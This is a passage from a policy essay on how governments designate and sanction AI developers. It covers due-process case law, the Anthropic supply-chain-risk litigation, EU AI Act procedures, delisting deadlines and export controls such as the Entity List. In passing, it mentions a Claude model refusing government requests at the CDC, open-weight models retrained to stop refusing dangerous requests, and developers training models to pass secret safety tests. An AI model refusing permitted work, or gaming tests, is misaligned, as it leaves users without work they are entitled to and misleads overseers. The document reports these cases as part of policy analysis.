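| 66 (June 8) | The agency checks again and starts a daily fine if the summary is still missing | A week lets officials examine a correction that arrived on the last day |
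| 96 (July 8) | Northfield loses access to new government contracts if it still has not published | Thirty days of fines have shown that money alone is not enough |

An appeal would suspend Northfield's fine until the reviewer decided, because waiting for the summary puts nobody in immediate danger. Calder's order would stay in force during an appeal unless the reviewer found no emergency. If Northfield omitted the summary again within two years, the agency could shorten the cure period to a week, since the company would already know what it had to publish.

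## Notice, hearing, appeal and removal

Northfield and Calder can both appeal in these timetables. But an appeal does little for a developer that doesn't know what the agency thinks it did wrong, or whose appeal goes back to the official who made the decision. American lawyers call the protections against these problems *due process*. These protections may let a careless developer delay sanctions, but they may also be the only way a developer listed by mistake can save its business.

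### What a fair procedure contains

| Element | What it means for a developer | Can it wait until after an urgent order? |
|---|---|---|
| A known rule | The norm was public before the developer acted | No |
| Notice | The developer learns that the agency plans to list or restrict it | Yes, but only until the order arrives |
| Reasons | The agency explains in writing which norm the developer broke and how | A short version comes with the order, and the full finding can follow |
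| Access to evidence | The developer sees the logs, test results and documents behind the decision | Partly, but it needs at once whatever would let it fix the problem |
| A chance to answer | The developer can point out mistakes and offer a remedy | A full hearing can wait, but a phone call usually doesn't have to |
| A decision-maker without a stake | The official has no shares in a rival and is not negotiating a contract with the developer | No |
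| Review by a court | A judge can cancel the decision | Yes, for days or weeks |

A published norm and an impartial official are the two elements that can never be postponed, but they add no time in an emergency because the government can publish the norm and appoint the official months earlier. Giving reasons takes a little longer, but an official who can't explain on one page why a model is dangerous is probably not ready to restrict it. Without reasons, a developer would struggle to propose a narrower remedy.

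### When the hearing has to come first

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The court weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and how far a hearing would reduce that risk, and the burden the extra procedure would place on the government and the public. Eldridge lost because the decision to stop benefits depended mostly on doctors' written reports, and he would receive his missed payments if he won a later hearing.

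A developer has a better argument on that last point because nobody can bring back the customers who left while it was on the list. The Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually challenge federal decisions, also doesn't provide for damages.

The earlier example of false designations gives rough numbers for the test. In it, one examination of 20 developers flagged, on average, 3.6 that were in breach and 1.6 that were innocent. Suppose ten days' notice lets half of the innocent developers, 0.8 on average, clear themselves, and that the harm from a real breach builds up evenly while the agency waits. The costs below are the invented ones used earlier.

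| Sanction | Cost to an innocent developer | Harm averted per breach | Saved by ten days' notice | Lost by ten days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public listing | $20 million | $30 million over a year | $16 million | $3 million |
| Urgent suspension | $50 million | $200 million over two weeks | $40 million | $514 million |

The agency should notify a developer before listing it, because a ten-day delay makes little difference to a harm that takes a year to build up. The suspension should not wait for this notice, but a six-hour delay to call the developer costs only about $13 million, so the call is worth making if it clears at least one innocent developer in five. The agency should hold the full hearing soon after the suspension starts.

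### When naming gets no protection

A developer can use the *Mathews* test only if the government has taken away something the Constitution protects, and a good reputation alone doesn't count. In *Paul v. Davis*, also from 1976, police in Louisville, Kentucky, had sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters". It included a photograph of Edward Davis, who had been arrested for shoplifting but never convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to due process. He could still have sued for defamation under state law. A developer named by a federal agency doesn't have that option, because the federal government has kept its immunity from libel and slander claims.

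The result changes if the label comes with a legal disadvantage, a combination courts call *stigma-plus*. In an earlier case, a police chief posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman for a year. She was entitled to notice and a hearing because she had lost a right that everyone else in town had.

In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule to a government list of companies. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on its list of "Chinese military companies". Listed companies automatically lose access to certain federal contracts, grants and loans. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the court that this exclusion was enough for the rule to apply, even though Hesai had not identified a contract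 it wanted. The court said the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing, before making the listing final.

The department argued that advance warning would let companies hide their ties to China by moving assets or concealing their owners. The court wanted a specific explanation of how Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list for months, would do this, and did not accept a general appeal to national security.

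The same rule would apply to a list of AI developers as soon as the list affected who could sell to the government. If the list had no legal consequences, a US agency could probably publish Northfield's entry without warning, unless a statute required more. The agency should give notice anyway, because weighing the burdens against the benefits gives the same result whether or not the Constitution applies. In the EU, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure that would harm them, with no need to show a "plus".

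### Anthropic and the supply chain label

The best-known American case about designating an AI developer began when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. The case did not concern a failure to meet safety norms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company believed Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

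On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that they had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men made their announcements on social media. CGTN (2026) reports that the government had never before publicly designated an American company under these procurement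 laws.

The formal determination came four days later, on March 3. It used two statutes, and the differences between them later decided the two court cases:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
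| Prior notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| First court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

Both statutes require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth made that finding under both, and also used the urgency exception in section 4713. Anthropic received his letters on March 4, but its appeal brief states that it did not receive the determination itself until March 19 (Anthropic, 2026). By then it had already sued in both courts, partly because section 4713 gives a company only 60 days after notice to sue (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

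On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm and promised to work quickly. But they weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against interfering with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

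### The California ruling

Lin ruled in the final decision of August 27 that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer before the government acted. The only analysis behind the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government's lawyers then stopped defending the claim.

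*Mathews* is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Anthropic could have corrected it in a letter, but it learned of the memo only through the lawsuit. Before then, it knew that the department disliked its contract terms, but not that officials suspected it of having a back door into military systems. Lin also found no urgency that justified skipping notice, because the department itself decides when to install a new model.

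She rejected the designation on other grounds too. Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation. Hegseth had repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures, but the record contained no discussion of any. The government also conceded that no statute allowed him to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

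### Why the due-process claim failed in Washington

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. According to the National Law Review, the majority accepted that the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, so a hearing afterwards was enough. The department had reconsidered its decision but confirmed it on June 3, three months after the determination, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

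The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the department's own timetable, which allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Even if replacing software in live operations takes time and stopping new uses does not, that doesn't explain why the department couldn't send Anthropic the memo a week earlier, especially as Hegseth had already given the company a three-day ultimatum in person.

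The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the *Hesai* decision, which other judges of the same court had issued five weeks earlier. In *Hesai*, the government argued that the missing notice had done no harm because Hesai had not shown what evidence it would have offered. Garcia refused to assume that an answer from Hesai would have changed nothing. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, the *Anthropic* majority assumed that giving the company a chance to respond would have changed nothing. The cases differ because section 4713 has an express exception for urgent cases and the law behind Hesai's listing does not, but that exception doesn't show that a hearing would have been useless.

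The wording of the statute may have mattered more than the procedure. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training restrictions into it. It accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that section 4713 did not require one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had refused government requests before, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin gave that episode little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

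Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent she argued that because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute, it should have a similar meaning, limited to subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Under the majority's reading, according to the National Law Review, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might be a supply chain risk, because it could also "deny" the government access.

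### Two views of retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech. Both courts asked whether Anthropic's public statements had caused the designation, and they interpreted much the same events in opposite ways.

Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had motivated the punishment. It came one day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth condemned the company's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael cited its statements to the press in his memo as a reason the risk had grown. The department had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without calling the company a risk. To win, the government had to prove that it *would* have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet, not just that it *could* have. On March 4, after finishing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin thought a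 department that feared sabotage would not have been trying to close a deal.

The D.C. Circuit majority thought the continuing negotiations helped the government's case. The department had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy for AI regulation, and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles about limits on AI. In the majority's view, the new factor was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term the department considered essential.

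The two results are easier to reconcile than the two accounts of the motive. A contract dispute can explain the measures the D.C. Circuit reviewed, in which the department stopped buying from Anthropic and told its contractors not to use Claude in defence work. But it can't explain why agencies with no military role also had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business. Lin reviewed those wider measures, which look much more like punishment.

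### Where the case stands

Lin's permanent injunction and the section 4713 designation both remain in place, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Contractors must still keep Claude out of their work for the Defense Department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic's customers.

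On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No public report of a decision had appeared by the start of December 2026.

The courts also disagreed about how much the label had hurt Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin had given little weight to Anthropic's growth after March, because by then her injunction had blocked most of the measures. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on Nasdaq, though it still claims the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

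### Xiaomi's quick win

A company may do better in court by showing that the evidence against it is weak than by objecting only to the procedure. In January 2021 the Defense Department put Xiaomi, the Chinese smartphone maker, on an earlier list of companies with alleged military ties, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the designation on March 12, three days before the restrictions were due to begin.

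The department had relied mainly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder for his contribution to Chinese socialism and on the company's investment in 5G and AI. Contreras observed that hundreds of other business leaders had received the award, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. Neither the award nor the investment came close to showing that the Chinese military controlled Xiaomi. In May the department agreed to withdraw the designation.

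Xiaomi came off the list about four months after it was added. Hesai won its appeal in 2026 but stayed on the list, because the court sent the case back for a proper procedure without cancelling the designation. Anthropic lost under section 4713. The government had dropped its claim that the company could control an installed model, but the court found the remaining evidence sufficient because the definition was so broad. A legislature that wants courts to catch false designations therefore has to define failure narrowly enough for evidence to disprove it.

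### Kadi and the right to see the evidence

Europe's highest court considered whether people on a sanctions list must be given reasons and evidence in two rulings about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU froze his assets in October 2001 because a United Nations committee had listed him as associated with al-Qaeda. He received neither the reasons nor the evidence.

In 2008 the Court of Justice held that this violated Kadi's rights. It accepted that a freeze has to come without warning, since the person could otherwise move the money. But it held that the authorities had to give their reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could defend himself. The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that they could correct the procedure. The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons, considered his reply and listed him again.

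Kadi won for the second time in July 2013. The court held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that the authorities, not Kadi, have to prove it. If the authorities want to keep evidence from him for security reasons, the judges can examine it and consider whether giving him a summary would protect the secret. If the authorities won't show the judges the evidence, the court decides on the material it has. In Kadi's case, no evidence supported the reasons that were clear enough to test.

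This standard is stricter than general deference on national security, but Kadi waited almost twelve years to benefit from it, and by then the UN had already removed him from its list, in 2012. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in far less time, so it needs both the right to see the evidence and the short deadlines of the aviation rules.

### What the EU AI Act promises developers

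Article 94 of the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights that EU law already gives companies in disputes over product safety. The Commission must give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it takes a measure. It must state the exact grounds for its decision, send the decision to the developer without delay and explain how to challenge it. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible and then promptly review the measure. Article 101 also requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

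Section 4713 is similar on paper, requiring notice first except in urgent cases. Neither law sets a limit in days for "as soon as possible" or "as soon as practicable", and the Anthropic case shows why this matters. If the Commission restricted Calder's model over a jailbreak, Calder would have a right to a prompt hearing but no deadline for it. Detailed rules under the AI Act could set one, and the five days used in the aviation procedure would be a sensible choice.

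### Getting off the list

A developer that has corrected its failure should come off the list even if the original decision was right, because a sanction that a company can't end by changing its behaviour gives it no reason to change. This requires a clear description of what counts as a correction, which Anthropic did not have. Hegseth's letter made the section 3252 designation immediate and permanent. In court the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin concluded from this that the company could not have avoided the designation even by accepting the department's terms on February 27.

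The government also needs a deadline for answering removal requests. In July 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group that had asked the State Department to remove it from the American list of terrorist organizations. The court left the group on the list while the Secretary of State reconsidered. The law gives her 180 days to decide such a request, but almost two years later she still had not decided. In June 2012 the court gave her four months and said it would cancel the listing itself if she had not decided by then. She removed the group in September.

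In 2011 the UN changed the rules for its al-Qaeda list so that a person no longer stays on it just because governments do nothing. An independent ombudsperson now examines each request for removal. If she recommends removal, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep the listing or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

Suppose an auditor finds that Calder has repeatedly skipped tests it promised in its safety framework. The agency lists the breach and bars Calder from new government contracts. The deadlines below are only examples.

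| Step | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| Calder submits a written plan to run the missing tests and change how it approves releases | 15 days after the listing | The entry records that there is no plan |
| The agency accepts the plan or lists what is missing | 10 days after receiving it | The plan counts as accepted |
| An independent auditor checks the work | 30 days after Calder reports that it has finished | Calder can choose another auditor from the agency's approved list |
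| The agency decides on removal | 10 days after the audit | Calder comes off the list |
| The listing expires | 12 months after it began | It ends unless the agency has made a new finding on current evidence |

Under the plan, the agency can't add demands later, and Calder can't claim success after fixing only part of the problem. The agency should choose the auditor, with Calder paying, and nobody who worked on the failed releases should do the checking.

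Automatic removal suits this case because the audit has already established whether Calder did the work. It would be riskier for a model that might still help someone build a weapon, since an overworked agency could release it just by missing a deadline. Khan had a similar objection to OpenAI's plan for federal testing. For such a model, a missed deadline should send the decision to an independent reviewer, who would have a few days to make it.

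Expiry has the opposite weakness, because a stubborn developer could fix nothing and wait for the year to end. But if the failure continues, the agency will have had twelve months to collect evidence of it, and a new finding should be easy to make. Federal purchasing rules have long worked this way for suspended contractors, whose suspensions normally end after a year, or eighteen months at most, unless the government has started legal proceedings.

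The agency should also record why it removed a developer from the list. The difference between "corrected" and "listed in error" matters to customers, and a developer that did nothing wrong should not have to explain it to them. The agency should send the correction to everyone who received the original notice. Countries that left the money-laundering grey list recovered only part of the capital they had lost, so removing a developer's name without telling anyone will probably not bring customers back.

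### Safeguards against political use

Officials could misuse a list of developers that fail safety norms to target a critic or help a favoured rival. The Anthropic case suggests several protections, though it arose from a contract dispute.

The most basic safeguard is a narrow definition of failure. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, a developer can become a supply chain risk because it trained its model to refuse certain requests, which many safety norms call for. A law on safety designations should therefore state that a published safety restriction, public criticism or the refusal of a contract term is not in itself a breach. Government customers could still buy from another developer. Lin accepted that the Defense Department was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one.

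The people who negotiate with a developer should not assess its risk. Michael led the contract talks for the department and also wrote the memo that declared Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. For an AI list, a technical body such as CAISI could make the finding and a separate panel could decide on the sanction. Its members would be harder to pressure if they had fixed terms and a minister could not dismiss them over an unwelcome decision.

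Officials should not announce a designation before the written finding exists. Trump and Hegseth announced one on February 27 and the formal analysis came afterward, so the officials who wrote it already knew what their superiors expected. A law could void any sanction that an official announces before the finding is written, except in an emergency.

The agency should also have to compare the developer with its competitors. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. If officials had been required to explain at the start why only Anthropic deserved the label, they would have noticed this or had to defend treating the company differently. The same comparison would have helped before the June 2026 order against Fable 5.

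Finally, the legislature should receive an explanation that it can check. Section 3252 already requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent committees six identical letters that did not discuss milder measures. The requirement would have more force if a designation took effect only after the explanation was complete, again with an exception for emergencies.

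Most of these safeguards allow an urgent order to come first, and the rest require only that the government appoint the right people in advance. This answers an objection officials can raise, that using two separate bodies and a comparison with competitors might add a week or two to a decision, which could be far too long during an attack on hospitals. For a skipped report or a dispute that has already lasted months, a week makes little difference.

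Secrecy is a harder problem. An agency that shows a developer its evidence may reveal a source in a foreign government or the employee who reported the breach. It may also have to reveal the questions in a secret safety test, which the developer could then train its next model to pass. A summary of the evidence often solves this, but some summaries are too vague to answer. A developer can't rebut the claim that its model "performed dangerously on classified tasks" without knowing what the model did.

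Britain uses *special advocates* for such cases. They are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the affected person, but normally can't discuss the case with that person once they have seen it. For an AI developer, an independent technical expert with the same access might help more, since the dispute will often be about whether a test measured what the agency claims. The expert could rerun the test and report the result without disclosing its questions.

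Governments should still have to show that they have a secret to protect. In the California case, the Defense Department argued that section 3252 allowed it to limit what it told Anthropic. It later filed its entire record of the decision on the court's public docket.

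## Developers outside the government's reach

A developer with no offices or bank accounts in a country can ignore that country's fines, as Italy's dispute with DeepSeek suggested. But the government can still give orders to people and companies in its territory that deal with the developer. How much these orders hurt the developer depends on how much it needs those people and companies.

### What a government can still control

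| Point of control | Who has to obey | What the developer loses | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers and exporters | New computing power | Chips it already owns, smuggles or rents |
| Cloud services | Cloud companies | Rented computing power, and customers who use its models there | Cloud companies in other countries |
| App stores | Mainly Apple and Google | New users of its app | Its website, and apps that people have already installed |
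| Public purchasing | Agencies and their contractors | Government customers | Everyone else |
| Payments | Banks and card companies | Subscribers | Giving the product away |
| Market access | Importers, and the developer if it wants to sell | Legal sales in the country | Selling elsewhere |

The United States has the most control over chips because it claims authority over many foreign products that rely on American technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting AI chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that the order lacked a footnote extending such restrictions to foreign-made goods. A Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's processors. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule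 already covers advanced AI chips from any country, so the gap probably matters only for weaker ones.

Renting chips is a larger gap. The Commerce Department has said in past opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, so a developer that can't buy advanced chips may still use them in someone else's data centre. Apex, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, buys computing capacity in Southeast Asia for its parent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. This limits who can own the chips there, but the owners can still rent them out unless another rule or a licence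 condition forbids it.

Governments without a chip industry rely more on controlling access to their markets. The EU's AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, which gives the Commission a local contact. Free and open models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

### Models that cannot be recalled

All of these controls weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the files and run the model on their own computers, without an internet connection or the developer's permission. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours, whereas DeepSeek cannot delete other people's copies of its open models.

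The copies also end up inside other products. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a report by two Republican House committee chairmen, released on November 20, 2026. Airbnb told their investigators that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The report found that such use is widespread but hard to track, and that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. A ban would therefore be costly for many American companies, and the government would struggle to find out who was ignoring it.

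A listing can still persuade cloud companies to stop offering the model and large customers to look for another. If it cuts off the developer's supply of chips, it can also make the next model harder to build. When a dangerous model is already public, the agency has to protect the likely targets instead, for example by warning hospitals about the software flaws the model can exploit.

### How the Entity List works

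The main American tool against foreign technology companies is the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send to listed companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the list. Its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out how the government adds and removes names.

1. An agency on the End-User Review Committee proposes a company. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury.
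2. The committee votes within 30 days of receiving the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company.
3. An agency that disagrees with the result can take the matter to two higher committees and finally to the President.
4. BIS drafts the listing and publishes it.
5. Suppliers then need a licence for the items named in the company's entry. The entry also specifies how BIS will judge applications, often with a presumption of denial.
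6. The company can ask in writing for removal. The committee has the same 30 days to vote, but removal must be unanimous, and the company can't use the export rules' ordinary appeal procedure.

The unanimity rule makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose a developer deserves removal and each of four agencies, judging independently, has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. All four will agree only about 66 percent of the time, but at least three will agree about 95 percent of the time. An agency with a diplomatic reason to keep the developer listed can also block removal, no matter how well the developer has corrected its failure.

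The grounds for listing also fit AI safety poorly. The Bureau of Industry and Security must reasonably believe that a company is involved in, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. A developer that skips a test for biological weapons does not obviously meet this standard, but one that works for a hostile army does, even if it passes every test.

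The list also doesn't stop an American from downloading a listed company's model, because it limits only what suppliers may send to the company.

### Zhipu and the listings that waited

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department added the Beijing developer Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. The department accused them of advancing China's military modernization through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments eight months earlier, but the listing did not depend on whether it had kept them.

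Two months later the Trump administration listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also on military grounds. The same round included six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, some of which had helped their parent get around its 2023 listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, has kept developing models since it was listed. The listing may still have slowed it down, since nobody knows what it would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. In September 2026, American security agencies named it among six Chinese companies linked to large-scale copying of American models' abilities through distillation.

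DeepSeek's case shows how a listing can stall after the responsible officials have approved it. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a June Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes some of the 100-plus companies that the committee approved in 2025 but the administration did not list. One source said that at least 75 Chinese entities in chip production and AI modelling had gone through the process. Others had supplied Russian drones that were recovered in Poland. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. BIS had published no additions of any kind since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The rules gave the committee 30 days to vote but set no deadline for BIS to publish the result.

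BIS has since resumed listing companies, and on November 23, 2026, it added Megaspeed, Apex and five others in Southeast Asia because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. DeepSeek was not among the seven. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous". The American inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list in June 2025, about 17 months before the government listed it. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a blacklisting decision within 30 days. In cases like DeepSeek's, such a deadline would help only if it also covered publication.

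### What retaliation does to a trigger

China can retaliate against American companies when the United States lists Chinese ones. On June 22, 2026, it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities, including the mining companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ban took effect the same day. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a Chinese official who presented the ban as a response to Washington adding more Chinese firms to a list of military-linked companies.

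The two governments have also imposed restrictions on each other. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would have made it harder to buy chips through a subsidiary. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), Washington agreed to the suspension in exchange for a pause in Chinese restrictions on rare earths.

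Retaliation changes the earlier calculation of how sure an agency must be before it acts. Let *R* be the cost of retaliation, which the government's own country pays whether or not the developer is guilty. With *C* as the harm to an innocent developer and *L* as the harm averted if it is guilty, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > (*C* + *R*) / (*C* + *L*)

For a measure with *C* at $50 million and *L* at $200 million, the required certainty was 20 percent. Retaliation that costs $100 million raises it to 60 percent. If retaliation costs $200 million, no evidence is strong enough, because the retaliation costs as much as the loss the sanction could prevent.

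An administration may therefore have sensible reasons to hold back a listing. But the developer can make the same calculation, and it will learn that its chance of being listed depends more on trade talks than on its own conduct. Officials may also care little about harm to a foreign company. *C* is then close to zero, and they may act on weak evidence whenever relations are bad.

A trigger is not automatic if officials can suspend it without telling anyone. A law could require BIS to publish an approved listing within, say, ten days unless the President signs a waiver that gives the reason and expires after 90 days. The President could still protect a trade deal, but would have to do so openly and renew the waiver every 90 days.

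### Excluding a company or a whole country

Excluding DeepSeek from federal purchasing was easier than putting it on the Entity List. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products on July 24, 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the letter June 26. The public notice did not appear until October. Agencies can request exceptions, such as for work they could not otherwise do, and the department must review the order every year.

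Contractors must make a reasonable search for DeepSeek products in their work for civilian agencies and report any they find within three business days (The Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026). But the underlying rules, reproduced in the eCFR, do not require other private companies to remove these products, so a hospital with no federal contract can keep using them.

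The order also shows that these decisions are only loosely tied to a developer's conduct. According to CyberScoop, some of the department's privacy concerns could also apply to American models, and the order names none of the other Chinese developers that officials have accused of copying American models. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

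The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would go further and list models by country. Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025) reports that the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which assesses risks in government purchasing, would keep a list of AI models developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Federal agencies could not buy or use them without an exemption from Congress or the White House budget office. A model could come off the list with proof that no foreign adversary controls it.

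The bill does not appear to have become law. Its lead sponsor in the House, John Moolenaar, was one of the two chairmen who in November 2026 were still urging a federal ban on Chinese models beyond DeepSeek. The bill would have a serious flaw as a safety measure, because it would keep a Chinese developer on the list however thoroughly it tested its models, while leaving out careless developers in friendly countries.

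### Agreements between governments

A government cannot inspect a foreign developer's offices or stop its releases without help from the developer's own government. Several proposals therefore put the pressure on countries.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its auditors would check whether a country's rules and regulators meet international standards, and the country would supervise its own developers. Members could refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and stop exporting chips to that country. This resembles the money-laundering grey list, which also applies to countries and leaves them to supervise individual banks.

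A major power might accept certification because foreign inspectors would examine its regulators and would have less need to see its companies' secrets. It would also keep its access to members' markets. But a country with its own chips and a large home market could refuse. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, since a factory can use AI to design a chair without leaving any trace in the chair. If a country with ten developers lost its certificate over one of them, nine careful companies would suffer for a failure they couldn't correct. They would have good reason to lobby their government to deal with the tenth, and the scheme relies partly on that pressure.

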